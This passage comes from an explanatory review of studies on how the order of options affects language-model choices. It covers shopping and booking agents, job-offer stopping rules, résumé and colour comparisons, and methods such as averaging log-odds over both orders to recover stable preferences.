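where V is what a suitable order is worth to the customer and P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity that the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V to twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, V is $40, and a suitable meal at $18 gives a utility of $22. The same meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating that the customer asked for gives −$18.

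The agents accepted the first proposal to arrive in 60% to 100% of purchases, depending on the model and the market, and the third in close to none. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times. It was smaller in at least one case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

A blog post on Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* project reports how often individual models took the first proposal. GPT-4o did so every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93.3% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.7% and the open model GPT-OSS-20B in 80%. These are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each figure probably rests on about fifteen purchases. That is enough to show a strong tendency to take the first proposal, but the exact ratios can depend on a single purchase. For example, a 6.7% share for the third proposal would be one purchase.

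This habit hurts the customer only if a later proposal is cheaper or more suitable than the first. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses in a separate test of position in the search results, but they do not state whether the competing proposals here were also identical. If they were, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first, and if waiting had even a small drawback, accepting it was the best choice. The researchers' conclusion that speed can beat quality in such a market requires that some later proposals were better, which can't be established from the acceptance rates alone.

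The researchers suggest that the agents follow the threshold rule. However, the shares would be the same if the offers were equal and the agents habitually kept the first one, or if the agents paid as soon as they could without checking whether the offer was good enough. Making the second offer much cheaper would help only if the agent waited to see it. Making the first offer unacceptable would show whether the agent checks offers at all.

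GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little bias between positions in the list of search results but strongly favored the first proposal. An agent reading the list sees all the names before deciding whom to contact, but proposals arrive one by one, and the agent can pay for the first before seeing the others. Xiao and Yu's experiment has a similar contrast between active search and a full prompt, and in both cases the two settings differ in more than order.

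### More search results and worse purchases

In the main market, businesses differed in value because Bansal and colleagues drew each one's prices independently and gave only some of them the amenities a customer needed. They then varied how many search results the agent received, from 3 to 100, and measured customers' total utility. In the restaurant market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

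A longer list of results didn't have to make anyone worse off, because an agent with 100 results can ignore the last 97. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was, but contacting more didn't solve the problem. Microsoft reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred businesses and its customers' total still fell from 1,700 to 1,350. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

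Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists lead agents into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which fill the prompt with irrelevant text and make early proposals more likely to be poor. An agent that tends to accept early proposals then does worse. This is plausible, but they varied the length of the list without separately controlling which proposals came first, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from order.

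A low threshold could explain part of the decline, because an agent might settle for a suitable meal at a high price. But it couldn't explain why an agent paid for a meal that failed the customer's requirements, unless the agent misjudged the offer or didn't check it. The customers' needs and the agents' instructions stayed the same as the lists grew, so the customers' lower utility is evidence of worse searching or judgment, and gives no particular reason to think that the agents' values had changed.

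### Job offers one at a time

So far the agent's threshold has been an assumption. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tried to measure one in *What Do LLMs Want?* They gave eight open models a standard problem from labor economics, in which an unemployed worker receives a wage offer each day. The worker can accept it and earn that wage permanently, or refuse it, collect an unemployment benefit and wait for the next offer. The prompt states the average and spread of the offers and the worker's daily chance of dying.

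A worker who wants to maximize income should have a lowest acceptable wage, which depends on patience. Economists write patience as β, the weight that the worker gives to a dollar tomorrow compared with a dollar today. The worker should accept a wage w when

w / (1 − β) ≥ b + βE[v],

where b is the benefit and E[v] is the average value of facing tomorrow's offer. The left side is the value of earning w from today onwards, and the right side is the value of waiting.

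Suppose each day's offer is $100 or $200 with equal chance, the benefit is $50 and, for simplicity, workers live forever. At β = 0.5, accepting $100 is worth 100 / (1 − 0.5) = $200, the same as holding out for the $200 job. A less patient worker takes the $100 job and a more patient one waits. These two workers can see the same offers in the same order and still choose differently, in this case because their values differ.

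Each prompt in the study contained only one offer, so there was no sequence to reorder. Cook and colleagues varied the wage and checked whether each model had a clear switching point, refusing most offers below it and accepting most above it. The study therefore tests whether a model's stopping rule is consistent, which matters for any claim about how the order of offers affects the model's choices.

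The larger models did best. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, nearly always had a switching point. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model with 7 billion, accepted almost any offer. Two versions of Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning were less consistent than the ordinary version. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the unemployment benefit. No level of patience can justify that, because the worker would earn more by refusing every offer.

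Some clear switching points didn't correspond to any level of patience. Gemma 3's responses yielded 1,080 estimates of the switching point but only 874 of β, and Phi 4 Reasoning's yielded 758 and 324. In many of the cases with no estimate of β, the switching point was below the benefit.

The estimates of patience also varied a good deal. Average β was mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, and for nearly all the models the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.3 even when the wording stayed the same. In the example above, a worker with a β of 0.2 takes the $100 job and one with a β of 0.8 turns it down.

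The daily chance of dying gives another reason for doubt. A worker who is more likely to die tomorrow has less to gain from waiting and should accept a lower wage. In Cook and colleagues' regressions, this chance had no detectable effect on the switching points of seven models, and OLMo 2's rose with it. The average wage on offer predicted switching points much better. The models may have been using a rule of thumb, such as accepting anything close to the average, without working out what waiting was worth.

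*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) takes a more favorable view of such estimates. It cites the job-search study among the evidence that researchers can recover economically meaningful quantities from models' choices. It also notes a separate debate over whether preferences measured this way are stable at all. The job-search results give some support to both sides, since the larger models' switching points were fairly predictable but the patience inferred from them was not.

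An unstable threshold can easily look like an effect of order. Suppose the hotel agent finds A first on two runs. If its threshold is 6 on the first run and 8 on the second, it books A the first time and B the second, although neither the order nor its ranking of the hotels has changed. An experimenter who had also swapped the order of the hotels between those runs might attribute the different booking to the swap.

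## Position in a list shown all at once

A model that receives every hotel in one prompt can't miss hotel B by ending its search early, but it may still book whichever hotel is listed first. If it values A and B equally, the order only breaks a tie and the user loses nothing. But it may value B more and book A anyway because A was listed first.

### Résumés and paint colors

Yin and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, three small models that newer ones have since replaced. The models picked the stronger of two job candidates, or the better of two paint colors for a child's room. The researchers sorted the options into four tiers of quality. For Claude, the top tier of colors included Sky Blue and the bottom tier included Black. The models saw every pair in both orders and every set of three in all six.

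The table shows how often each model chose the first option of a pair at temperature 1. Each option came first equally often, so without a position effect the figure would be about 50%, even if the model strongly preferred one option. The researchers also ran the color test on a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Task | Model | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
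| Colors | GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Colors | Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Colors | Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Colors | Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| Résumés | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Résumés | Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Résumés | Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

All the models favored the first option in the top tier and the second in the bottom tier, though they switched at different points. Each color figure comes from a single pair, so it could reflect the particular colors as much as their quality. The résumé figures cover four professions, so they are better evidence of the pattern.

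Rubinstein and Salant's version of the threshold rule could explain the switch, but a habit of taking the first option can't. Their rule picks the first option that is good enough, or the last one on the list if none is. Yin and colleagues suggest instead that a model compares each option with a baseline learned in training, so good options benefit from coming first and poor ones suffer from it.

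Neither idea explains how the models chose among three options. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always took the middle one of three plain colors, and no ranking with ties broken by order can produce that. A model that always takes the middle option chooses B from the list A, B, C, and chooses C from the list B, C, A. It doesn't choose A from either list, so under partition independence, removing A shouldn't change either choice. But removing A from either list leaves B, C, and the model can't choose both B and C from it. A bonus for the middle position would fit the results, though it is unclear why a model would have one.

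### Ties and overturned preferences

Temperature zero can hide a preference, so Yin and colleagues asked the same questions again at temperature 1. They call a preference for B robust if the model picks B in both orders at temperature zero and more than half the time at temperature 1. They call it fragile if the choice depends on position at temperature zero but the model still picks B more than half the time at temperature 1. If the choice depends on position at temperature zero and splits evenly at temperature 1, they call the model indifferent.

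The invented example described earlier shows how the test works. A is worth 5, B is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. When A comes first, it leads by 0.1. The noise runs from −0.4 to +0.4, and A wins if it is above −0.1, which has probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. When B comes first, it leads by 0.3 and wins with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

If A and B were both worth 5, whichever came first would win with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The difference between 0.625 and 0.875 is therefore due to the preference, and both exceed one half because of the bonus for coming first.

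In the real color test at temperature zero, each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier, so position seemed to decide the choice in all twelve combinations of model and tier. After 600 comparisons of each pair at temperature 1, eight of the twelve showed a preference for one color. Claude 3 Haiku picked Black over Hot Pink 61% of the time, and Llama 3 8B picked Hot Pink over Burgundy 65% of the time. Most of the other preferences were around 54% to 56%. The published significance levels appear to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would probably leave seven of the eight significant.

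The same test on résumés found a preference in five of twelve pairs. In the clearest case, Llama 3 8B chose one résumé 66% of the time.

Yin and colleagues conclude that position can overturn a real preference, because at temperature zero these models chose the less favored option whenever it was in the winning position. The evidence supports this for slight preferences, but it can't show how often position overturns preferences in general, because the researchers picked pairs in which neither option consistently won. When the options came from neighboring tiers, the models chose the better one more often. A 55% preference for one color may also have little to do with how good it would look on a wall, since the model might just be more likely to produce that color's name.

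The test is less reliable when it indicates indifference. If the bonus in the example were 0.6, the first option would win every time despite the noise, so B would get half the choices even though it is worth more. Something similar may have happened with the résumés. GPT-4o-mini split its choices evenly between the two top-tier résumés, but in the main experiment it had always chosen the first candidate in that tier.

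The model's choices between men and women show how position can hide a preference. In the second tier, a woman listed first won 41% of the time and a man listed first won 6%, so the model clearly favored women. In the bottom tier, the first candidate never won, and the preference did not show.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that a bias toward the first option can look like indifference. They add that if a test shows both orders equally often, its results measure how a model chooses under that mix of orders, which may differ from a preference free of position effects.

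They instead measure influence in money. They showed shopping models two matched products, added a sales message to one and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. For each of six messages, the models chose the product with the message at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset the message ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The same method can measure the effect of position. If a model always books the first of two similar hotels, researchers could measure how much cheaper the second would have to be for the model to choose it.

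### Incomparable options and the small-improvement test

Yin and colleagues' categories don't include incomparability. A model that can't rank A against B might also choose whichever comes first, without having a preference for position that could be overturned.

The small discount that separates ties from incomparable options can help here too. Suppose a model books whichever of hotels A and B is listed first, and let A+ be hotel A with a dollar off. If A and B are tied, the model should choose A+ over B in either order. If it chooses A+ only when A+ is listed first, the hotels may be incomparable, or the model may favor the first option by more than a dollar's worth. Comparing A+ with A can help decide between these explanations.

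| Explanation | A+ against A | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|
| Tie, broken by position | A+ wins from either position | A+ wins from either position |
| Bonus for first place, worth more than the discount | First option wins | First option usually wins |
| Incomparable hotels, with the first as the default | A+ wins from either position | First option wins |

The test assumes that the model notices the dollar and that the bonus is the same in both comparisons. The second assumption may not hold, because two listings for the same hotel are easy to compare and position might matter less in easy comparisons. The pattern in the last row could then come from a model that has a faint preference between A and B, or from one that thinks one hotel is better but isn't sure which.

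Some tests of rationality don't separate these cases. In decision theory, a ranking is complete if, for any two options, it places one above the other or treats them as equal. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested completeness by asking language models to choose between two options, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and presenting each pair in both orders. The researchers counted both an answer like "incomparable" and a choice that changed with the order as failures.

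A model with a complete ranking can still change its choice when the order changes. It might rank two options as tied and take the first, or a bonus for position might override its ranking. The prompts allowed "Indifferent" as an answer, so a model could report a tie, but such reports may be unreliable. In one published example, a Qwen model choosing between $20 and $30 settled on "Indifferent" in its written reasoning, then answered with the $30.

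Tak and colleagues found that models did better overall on their rationality tests when they reasoned before answering. This could mean that reasoning gives a model a more definite ranking, or that it reduces the influence of position.

### Choosing from a page of products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop called ACES to study larger lists. An agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and chose one to buy. The prompt said that the shopper hadn't specified any requirements. In each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 pages with random positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges such as "Sponsored", so better products were no more likely to appear at the top.

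They fitted the choices to an equation in which each product has a score

U = position + badges + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(reviews) + product,

where ln is the natural logarithm and the last term covers everything else about the product. The chance of choosing a product is e^U divided by the sum of e^U for all eight. This treats position as a bonus that adds to the product's other attractions.

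Their estimates imply the following shares for eight identical products. If position had no effect, each would get 12.5%. The last column shows how much a seller could raise its price after moving from the bottom row to the top without losing share.

| Model | Best position | Worst position | Price increase offset by the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column (27%) | Bottom row, first column (3%) | 113% |
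| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column (37%) | Bottom row, third column (4%) | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column (20%) | Bottom row, second column (6%) | 17% |

A simpler test by the same researchers suggests that the influence of position depends on the comparison. If it were always this strong, it would often overturn large preferences. In the test, the eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the cheaper listing at least 99% of the time, and GPT-4.1 chose it about 91% of the time. The fitted equation predicts that each model would choose it only about one time in eight, averaged over all positions.

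The models did worse when one listing had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose that listing, but GPT-4.1 missed it 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 29%. Position may not be the only reason, because in their explanations the models sometimes treated all the listings as identical or dismissed a lower price as an error.

The price test is half of a small-improvement test, because it compares a slightly better listing with otherwise identical ones. The main experiment resembles the other half, because it compares different products. Position had little effect in the price test but a large effect in the main experiment, as incomparability predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because Allouah and colleagues didn't look for products that each model treated as evenly matched. Position could also matter more whenever a comparison is difficult, even if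 the model ranks the products.

The vague instructions may have contributed. The prompt didn't specify how to weigh a lower price against a better rating, so the agent had to decide for itself. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position and prioritize price, the effect of price became three to six times as strong. At that strength, the top row's advantage with Claude Sonnet 4 would offset a price increase of only about 24%, down from 113%, even if the advantage itself didn't shrink. But the agents still showed some position bias.

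Telling the models only to ignore position did much less. It made no detectable difference to the position effects in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the advantage of the top row by about a third and the disadvantage of the first two columns by more, but it strengthened the preference for the third column. The instruction gave Claude and GPT-4.1 a reason to stop if they were deliberately treating a high position as a sign of quality, so its failure suggests that the bias arises in a way they can't easily correct on request.

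Position still affected the agents' choices when the researchers gave them the products as a plain text list instead of screenshots, so the screenshots didn't cause the effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the first place in the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third.

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favored the bottom row, but the released version favored the top. Newer models have replaced Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and few studies have retested the effect on them. Buecheler and colleagues reported a bias toward the first option in October 2026, but they tested older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The closest evidence on current models is from Xiao and Yu, who found that position had little effect on wrong answers to factual questions when the models had all the evidence in one prompt,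 though it may still affect choices that have no correct answer.

Allouah and colleagues also left out reasoning models. Given Tak and colleagues' results, an agent that reasons before it buys might be less sensitive to position, but neither study tested that directly.

### Why order can affect a transformer

Nearly all of these language models are transformers. A transformer divides a prompt into short pieces of text called tokens and passes them through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different tokens. Most language models use a causal mask, which restricts each token to information from itself and earlier tokens.

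If hotel A comes first, the model can use A's description while it processes B's, but it processes A's without any information about B. It can use both full descriptions only when it processes the text after them, including the answer. If the hotels are swapped, the model processes A's description with information about B instead, so its computation is different even though the facts are the same.

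Transformers also use positional encoding, which gives the model information about the positions of tokens or the distances between them. This helps it distinguish "A is cheaper than B" from "B is cheaper than A". But as a result, the distance between a hotel's description and the answer can affect how much the description counts.

Yin and colleagues, citing work by Wu, Wang and colleagues, note that attention and positional encoding can together make a model favor certain parts of its input regardless of the text there. They distinguish this from the bias they measured, which depends on an option's place in a list of choices. The architecture makes such a bias possible but doesn't determine its direction. GPT-4o-mini has the same architecture when it picks the first of two excellent résumés as when it picks the second of two weak ones, so the difference must come from how the trained model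 responds to the résumés' content.

Order may matter more in longer prompts. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) changed the order of the inputs in several tasks with correct answers. GPT-4o mini's score hardly changed when it judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, but fell from 0.48 to 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it had to find the most relevant of several passages. The passages were longer than the sentences, but the task was also harder, so length may not be the reason for the larger drop.

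Guan and colleagues also discuss a method by McIlroy-Young and colleagues that changes the causal mask and positional encoding so that a model processes the options as an unordered set. This targets the source of the asymmetry, but the model wasn't trained to work this way, so its answers may get worse. Users of closed models can't make the change because they can't access the model's internals.

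## Rankings recovered when position is averaged out

Most users can't change how a model processes a list, but they can ask each question in both orders and combine the answers. If the model has a stable ranking behind its position bias, this should reveal it. Researchers have tried this with hotel bookings and hundreds of other outcomes, and the rankings they recovered often predict choices that weren't used to estimate them.

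### What asking in both orders cancels

The calculation is simplest in log-odds. A probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 27% becomes −1. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds back into a probability. Suppose a model favors hotel B over hotel A by v and gives a bonus of c to whichever comes first, both in log-odds. The chance that it chooses B is

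σ(v + c) when B comes first, and
σ(v − c) when A comes first.

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives the preference, v, and halving their difference gives the position effect, c. This works as long as c is the same in both orders.

Averaging the percentages is less accurate than averaging the log-odds. If v is 1 and c is 3, the model chooses B 98% of the time when B comes first and 12% when A does, for an average of 55%. Without the bonus, B would win 73% of the time. The average still favors the right hotel, as it would with any constant bonus, but it understates the preference. The log-odds are 4 and −2, which average to 1, the value of v.

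If a model always picks the first hotel, neither calculation works for a single pair. Sampling at a higher temperature can help, as in Yin and colleagues' example, and so can testing a variety of pairs. A bonus of 0.2 for being first can determine the choice between hotels worth 5.0 and 5.1, but not between hotels worth 5.0 and 5.5. So even at temperature zero, choices across many pairs can show how large a difference in value outweighs position.

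### Hotel bookings in New York

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) applied this method to 28 models from eight providers. The 3,600 booking tasks used 179 real New York hotels, priced from $45 to $1,650 a night. Half the tasks offered two hotels and half offered three. The price, the review score and four other details varied each time a hotel appeared, which let Kireyev estimate how much each detail mattered. The models answered each task in both orders at temperature zero, though Claude Haiku 4.5 did only the two-hotel tasks.

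For the two-hotel tasks, the chance that a model picks the first hotel, A, is

Pr(A) = σ(c + f(p_A) − f(p_B) + (x_A − x_B) · γ).

Here p is the price, f converts the price to a utility, x lists the hotel's other attributes and γ contains their weights. Swapping the hotels reverses the sign of every difference between them but does not change c. A constant preference for the hotel in first position therefore affects only c, not the weights on the hotels' attributes.

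Five small models picked the first option at least 88% of the time: Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kireyev calls them position-locked and leaves them out of the preference estimates. When the temperature rose to 0.7, four stayed locked. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, picked the first option only 52% of the time, but its choices still depended little on the hotels.

A model locked onto one position may still have preferences. Llama 3.1 8B responded weakly to price when it chose between two hotels. When it chose among five, it picked the first one only 61% of the time, and its estimated response to price was about three times as strong. Position bias in the two-hotel choices had probably been hiding some preference for cheaper rooms.

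The other 23 models responded to the hotels enough for Kireyev to estimate their preferences. For 20 of them, the estimates were precise enough to give a dollar value for one extra point on the ten-point review scale. At a typical rate of $250 a night, and with f proportional to the logarithm of the price, this is

willingness to pay = (review weight / size of price weight) × $250.

A model that chooses more consistently has larger weights on everything, so taking a ratio of weights removes differences in consistency. Willingness to pay ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. Within the GPT-5.4 family, it was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

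On the same two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Position alone can't explain this gap. Each pair appeared in both orders, so any model that chose only by position would book each hotel once and average the same price.

Kireyev also used the weights fitted to pairs to predict five models' choices in new tasks with five hotels each. The predictions were right 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the choices reflect something like a ranking.

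### Stable differences between models, unstable dollar values

Kireyev then changed the question format for six models. One version used JSON, a structured data format, and another listed the price first. A third told the model that it was booking for a value-conscious client, and a fourth let it reason before answering. The table shows the models' willingness to pay for one review point.

| Model | Original | JSON | Price first | Value-conscious client | Reasoning |
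|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $43 | $98 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $203 | $134 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $228 | $241 | $632 | Not run |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $173 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $465 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | No estimate | $1,406 | $1,063 | $147 |

The dollar values changed a good deal, but the order of the models changed much less. The rank correlation with the original order, where 1 means no change, was at least 0.89 in every version except the one with reasoning. In that version it was 0.70, because Phi-4 Mini fell from first to third. With only five models, a correlation of 0.70 is weak evidence of a stable order.

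The ranking of models can stay the same even when a model's choices change. In the original example, hotel B costs $130 and has a rating of 8.1, while hotel C costs $160 and has a rating of 9.0. With Gemma2 9B's weights from the original format, C's higher rating adds 1.56 × 0.9 = 1.40 to its score relative to B, and its higher price subtracts 5.56 × ln(160/130) = 1.15. If the hotels were otherwise alike, the model would choose C about 56% of the time.

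With the weights from the JSON version, the rating adds 1.10 and the price subtracts 1.49, so C's share falls to 40%. The estimates are uncertain, but they imply a preference reversal even with position averaged out. Gemma2 9B is the most price-sensitive of the models in both formats, but the format changes which hotel it favors.

### One utility scale for hundreds of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences over a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

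They fitted these answers with a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Outcome x has an average utility μx and a variance σx², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that B has an average utility of 9, A has an average of 7 and each has a variance of 2. B then wins with probability Φ(2/2), or 84%. If the variances rise to 8, B's chance falls to Φ(2/4), or 69%.

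The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also chose more decisively and consistently when the researchers varied the presentation of a pair, and the chance of a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest. The accuracy score measures only how often the fitted utilities predict the preferred outcome. Choices between outcomes that differ greatly are easy to predict, so a high score is weaker evidence of accuracy on close pairs, where order matters most.

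Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions with no list of options, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Position in the prompt can't explain this, but fame might, because a famous painting could both come to mind easily and do well in comparisons.

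The researchers also trained linear predictors on the models' internal activations for individual outcomes. These predicted the utilities more accurately in larger models. The result suggests that information about an outcome's utility is present before the model compares that outcome with anything, but doesn't prove that the model uses the information to choose.

### Are order-driven answers ties?

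For some pairs, the order of the outcomes affected the answer more than the outcomes themselves did. Critics took this as a sign that the preferences were weak or that the study was measuring something else. Mazeika and colleagues replied that some models express indifference this way. A model that values two outcomes equally but must answer "A" or "B" can break the tie by always answering "A". Each outcome is then chosen half the time across both orders, so the fit gives them equal average utilities.

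The evidence on ties only partly supports this reply. At a higher temperature, Yin and colleagues found slight preferences in about half of the pairs where position had seemed to determine the choice, though some of the remaining pairs may have been true ties.

The small-improvement test shows more clearly whether position only breaks ties between identical products. If it does, a small discount on the second product should change the choice. Buecheler and colleagues measured how much more the first of two identical products could cost before a model chose it only half the time.

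| Model | Price premium that offsets first place |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | At least 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | At least 80% |

Mazeika and colleagues' reply fits GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet well, because a price difference of about 1% was enough to override position. It doesn't fit GPT-4o mini, because position can outweigh a saving of several percent. That model does respond to price, choosing the more expensive of two identical products only 19% of the time when the gap is 30%. Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B barely respond to price, so this test can't show whether they are indifferent to it or have a position bias that overwhelms it.

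Treating every order-driven answer as a tie therefore erases some real preferences. Position bias also complicates Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent. A strong bias makes a model look less decisive by pulling its pooled choices towards 50%, as in the earlier example where 73% became 55%. The position-locked models in Kireyev's study were all small, so part of the trend could come from position bias weakening as models grow, even if their values became no more definite.

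### When the position effect doesn't cancel

Averaging can create a false preference if coming first helps one option more than the other, which is a worse error than erasing a slight preference. A position effect that varies with quality, as it did for the résumés and colors, doesn't cause this error on its own. If two excellent hotels both gain 2 from coming first and two poor ones both lose 2, the effect still cancels within each pair.

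But suppose that coming first is worth a to hotel A and b to hotel B. A low price might make a stronger impression when the agent reads it first, for example, so that a is larger than b. The average log-odds of choosing B are now

v + (b − a) / 2,

and half the difference between the bonuses looks like part of the hotels' value. The table shows two cases that produce exactly the same choices.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
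|---|---|---|
| B's advantage in value over A | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Bonus when A comes first | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Bonus when B comes first | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| B's share when B comes first | 77% | 77% |
| B's share when A comes first | 17% | 17% |
| B's average share | 47% | 47% |

The average favors A in both cases, but the agent values B more in case 1 and A more in case 2. Asking the same question thousands of times would not distinguish the cases, because two observed shares can't determine three unknown quantities.

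A third hotel, C, can help show whether the agent values A or B more. C is listed first in one comparison with A and in another with B. If C gets the same bonus for being first in both, the bonus affects A and B equally, and whichever does better against C is the one the agent values more. This wouldn't work if the bonus also depended on which hotel C was compared with.

Kireyev's equation has a single c, so it relies on the assumption that fails in case 1. If cheap hotels gained more from coming first than expensive ones, the price weight would include that extra gain, and the model would look more sensitive to price than it is.

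A constant bonus is easy to mistake for one that varies. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of trials overall, but in about 65% of trials where the sales message had little effect. A constant bonus could produce a similar difference, because it changes fewer choices when the options are further apart. With c = 0.62, the first option would win 65% of the time between equal options, but only 53% of the time when one option led by 3 and appeared first in half the trials.

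The researchers also tested directly whether the position effect changed with the price gap. Allowing for such a change moved the estimates for the four strongest messages by about one percentage point at most. This small shift is reassuring, but with only six pairs of products, the results were too uncertain to rule out a sizable interaction between position and price gap.

Even an average that weights both orders equally may describe neither. When a product carried the message "Only a few left in stock", GPT-4o would accept a price premium of up to 6.1% if the product came first, but only 0.9% if it came second. The midpoint is 3.5%, but the pooled estimate was 1.6%, because the researchers averaged the choice rates before finding the price at which the average reached one half. Suppose that at a premium of 2%, the model chose the product 80% of the time when it came first and never when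 it came second. The average would be 40%, which is below one half, so the pooled estimate would be less than 2%.

Buecheler and colleagues therefore call the pooled figure a "balanced-order summary". It predicts sales in a shop that shuffles its listings but not in one that always puts the same product first. The gap between positions was larger for Jev, a model that returns a choice directly instead of writing text. When a product claimed that more than 100,000 customers had chosen it, Jev would accept a pooled premium of 15.4%, but the premium was more than 26% when the product came first and 4.2% when it came second.

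### Is there a stable ranking to recover?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more sceptical. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they argue that a model's answers to questions about values largely result from how researchers ask. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large at temperature zero.

In one experiment, the models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The researchers reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in people's answers.

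In another experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of cover letters. GPT-4o had written the letters in each pair with the same content but a different cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Khan and colleagues varied whether the models compared the letters or rated them separately, how many points the scale had, what role the model played and whether it had to explain its reasoning. They tested the effect of each change on six cultural dimensions, and 13 of the 24 results were significant at the 1% level. Asking for reasoning produced the largest shifts.

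Part of this instability is an order effect, since reversing the answer scale changes only where each answer appears. Averaging over both directions could remove some of it, but would not remove the effect of asking for reasoning or changing the model's role. The cover letters were also a hard case, because each pair had the same content and the models may have had little reason to prefer either version.

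Khan and colleagues also challenged one of Mazeika and colleagues' best-known results, a calculation from thousands of forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, presenting each pair in both orders. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose the neutral midpoint every time on a five-point scale.

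This result fits more than one explanation, and a consistent answer in one format isn't enough to show which is right. GPT-4o may value the lives equally and break ties consistently when forced to choose. If it had broken them at random or by position, averaging over both orders and three trials should have brought every country close to the midpoint. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have a slight preference that it reports only when forced to choose, perhaps because it was trained to say that all lives are equal.

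A model's report that it is neutral is not decisive either. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred the objectives behind models' medical decisions. Many models were fairly coherent, but they were often poor at describing the objectives their decisions implied. A more informative test would keep the neutral option and change the number of lives. If GPT-4o remained neutral between one life in Japan and two in the United States, it would be hard to maintain that it values all lives equally.

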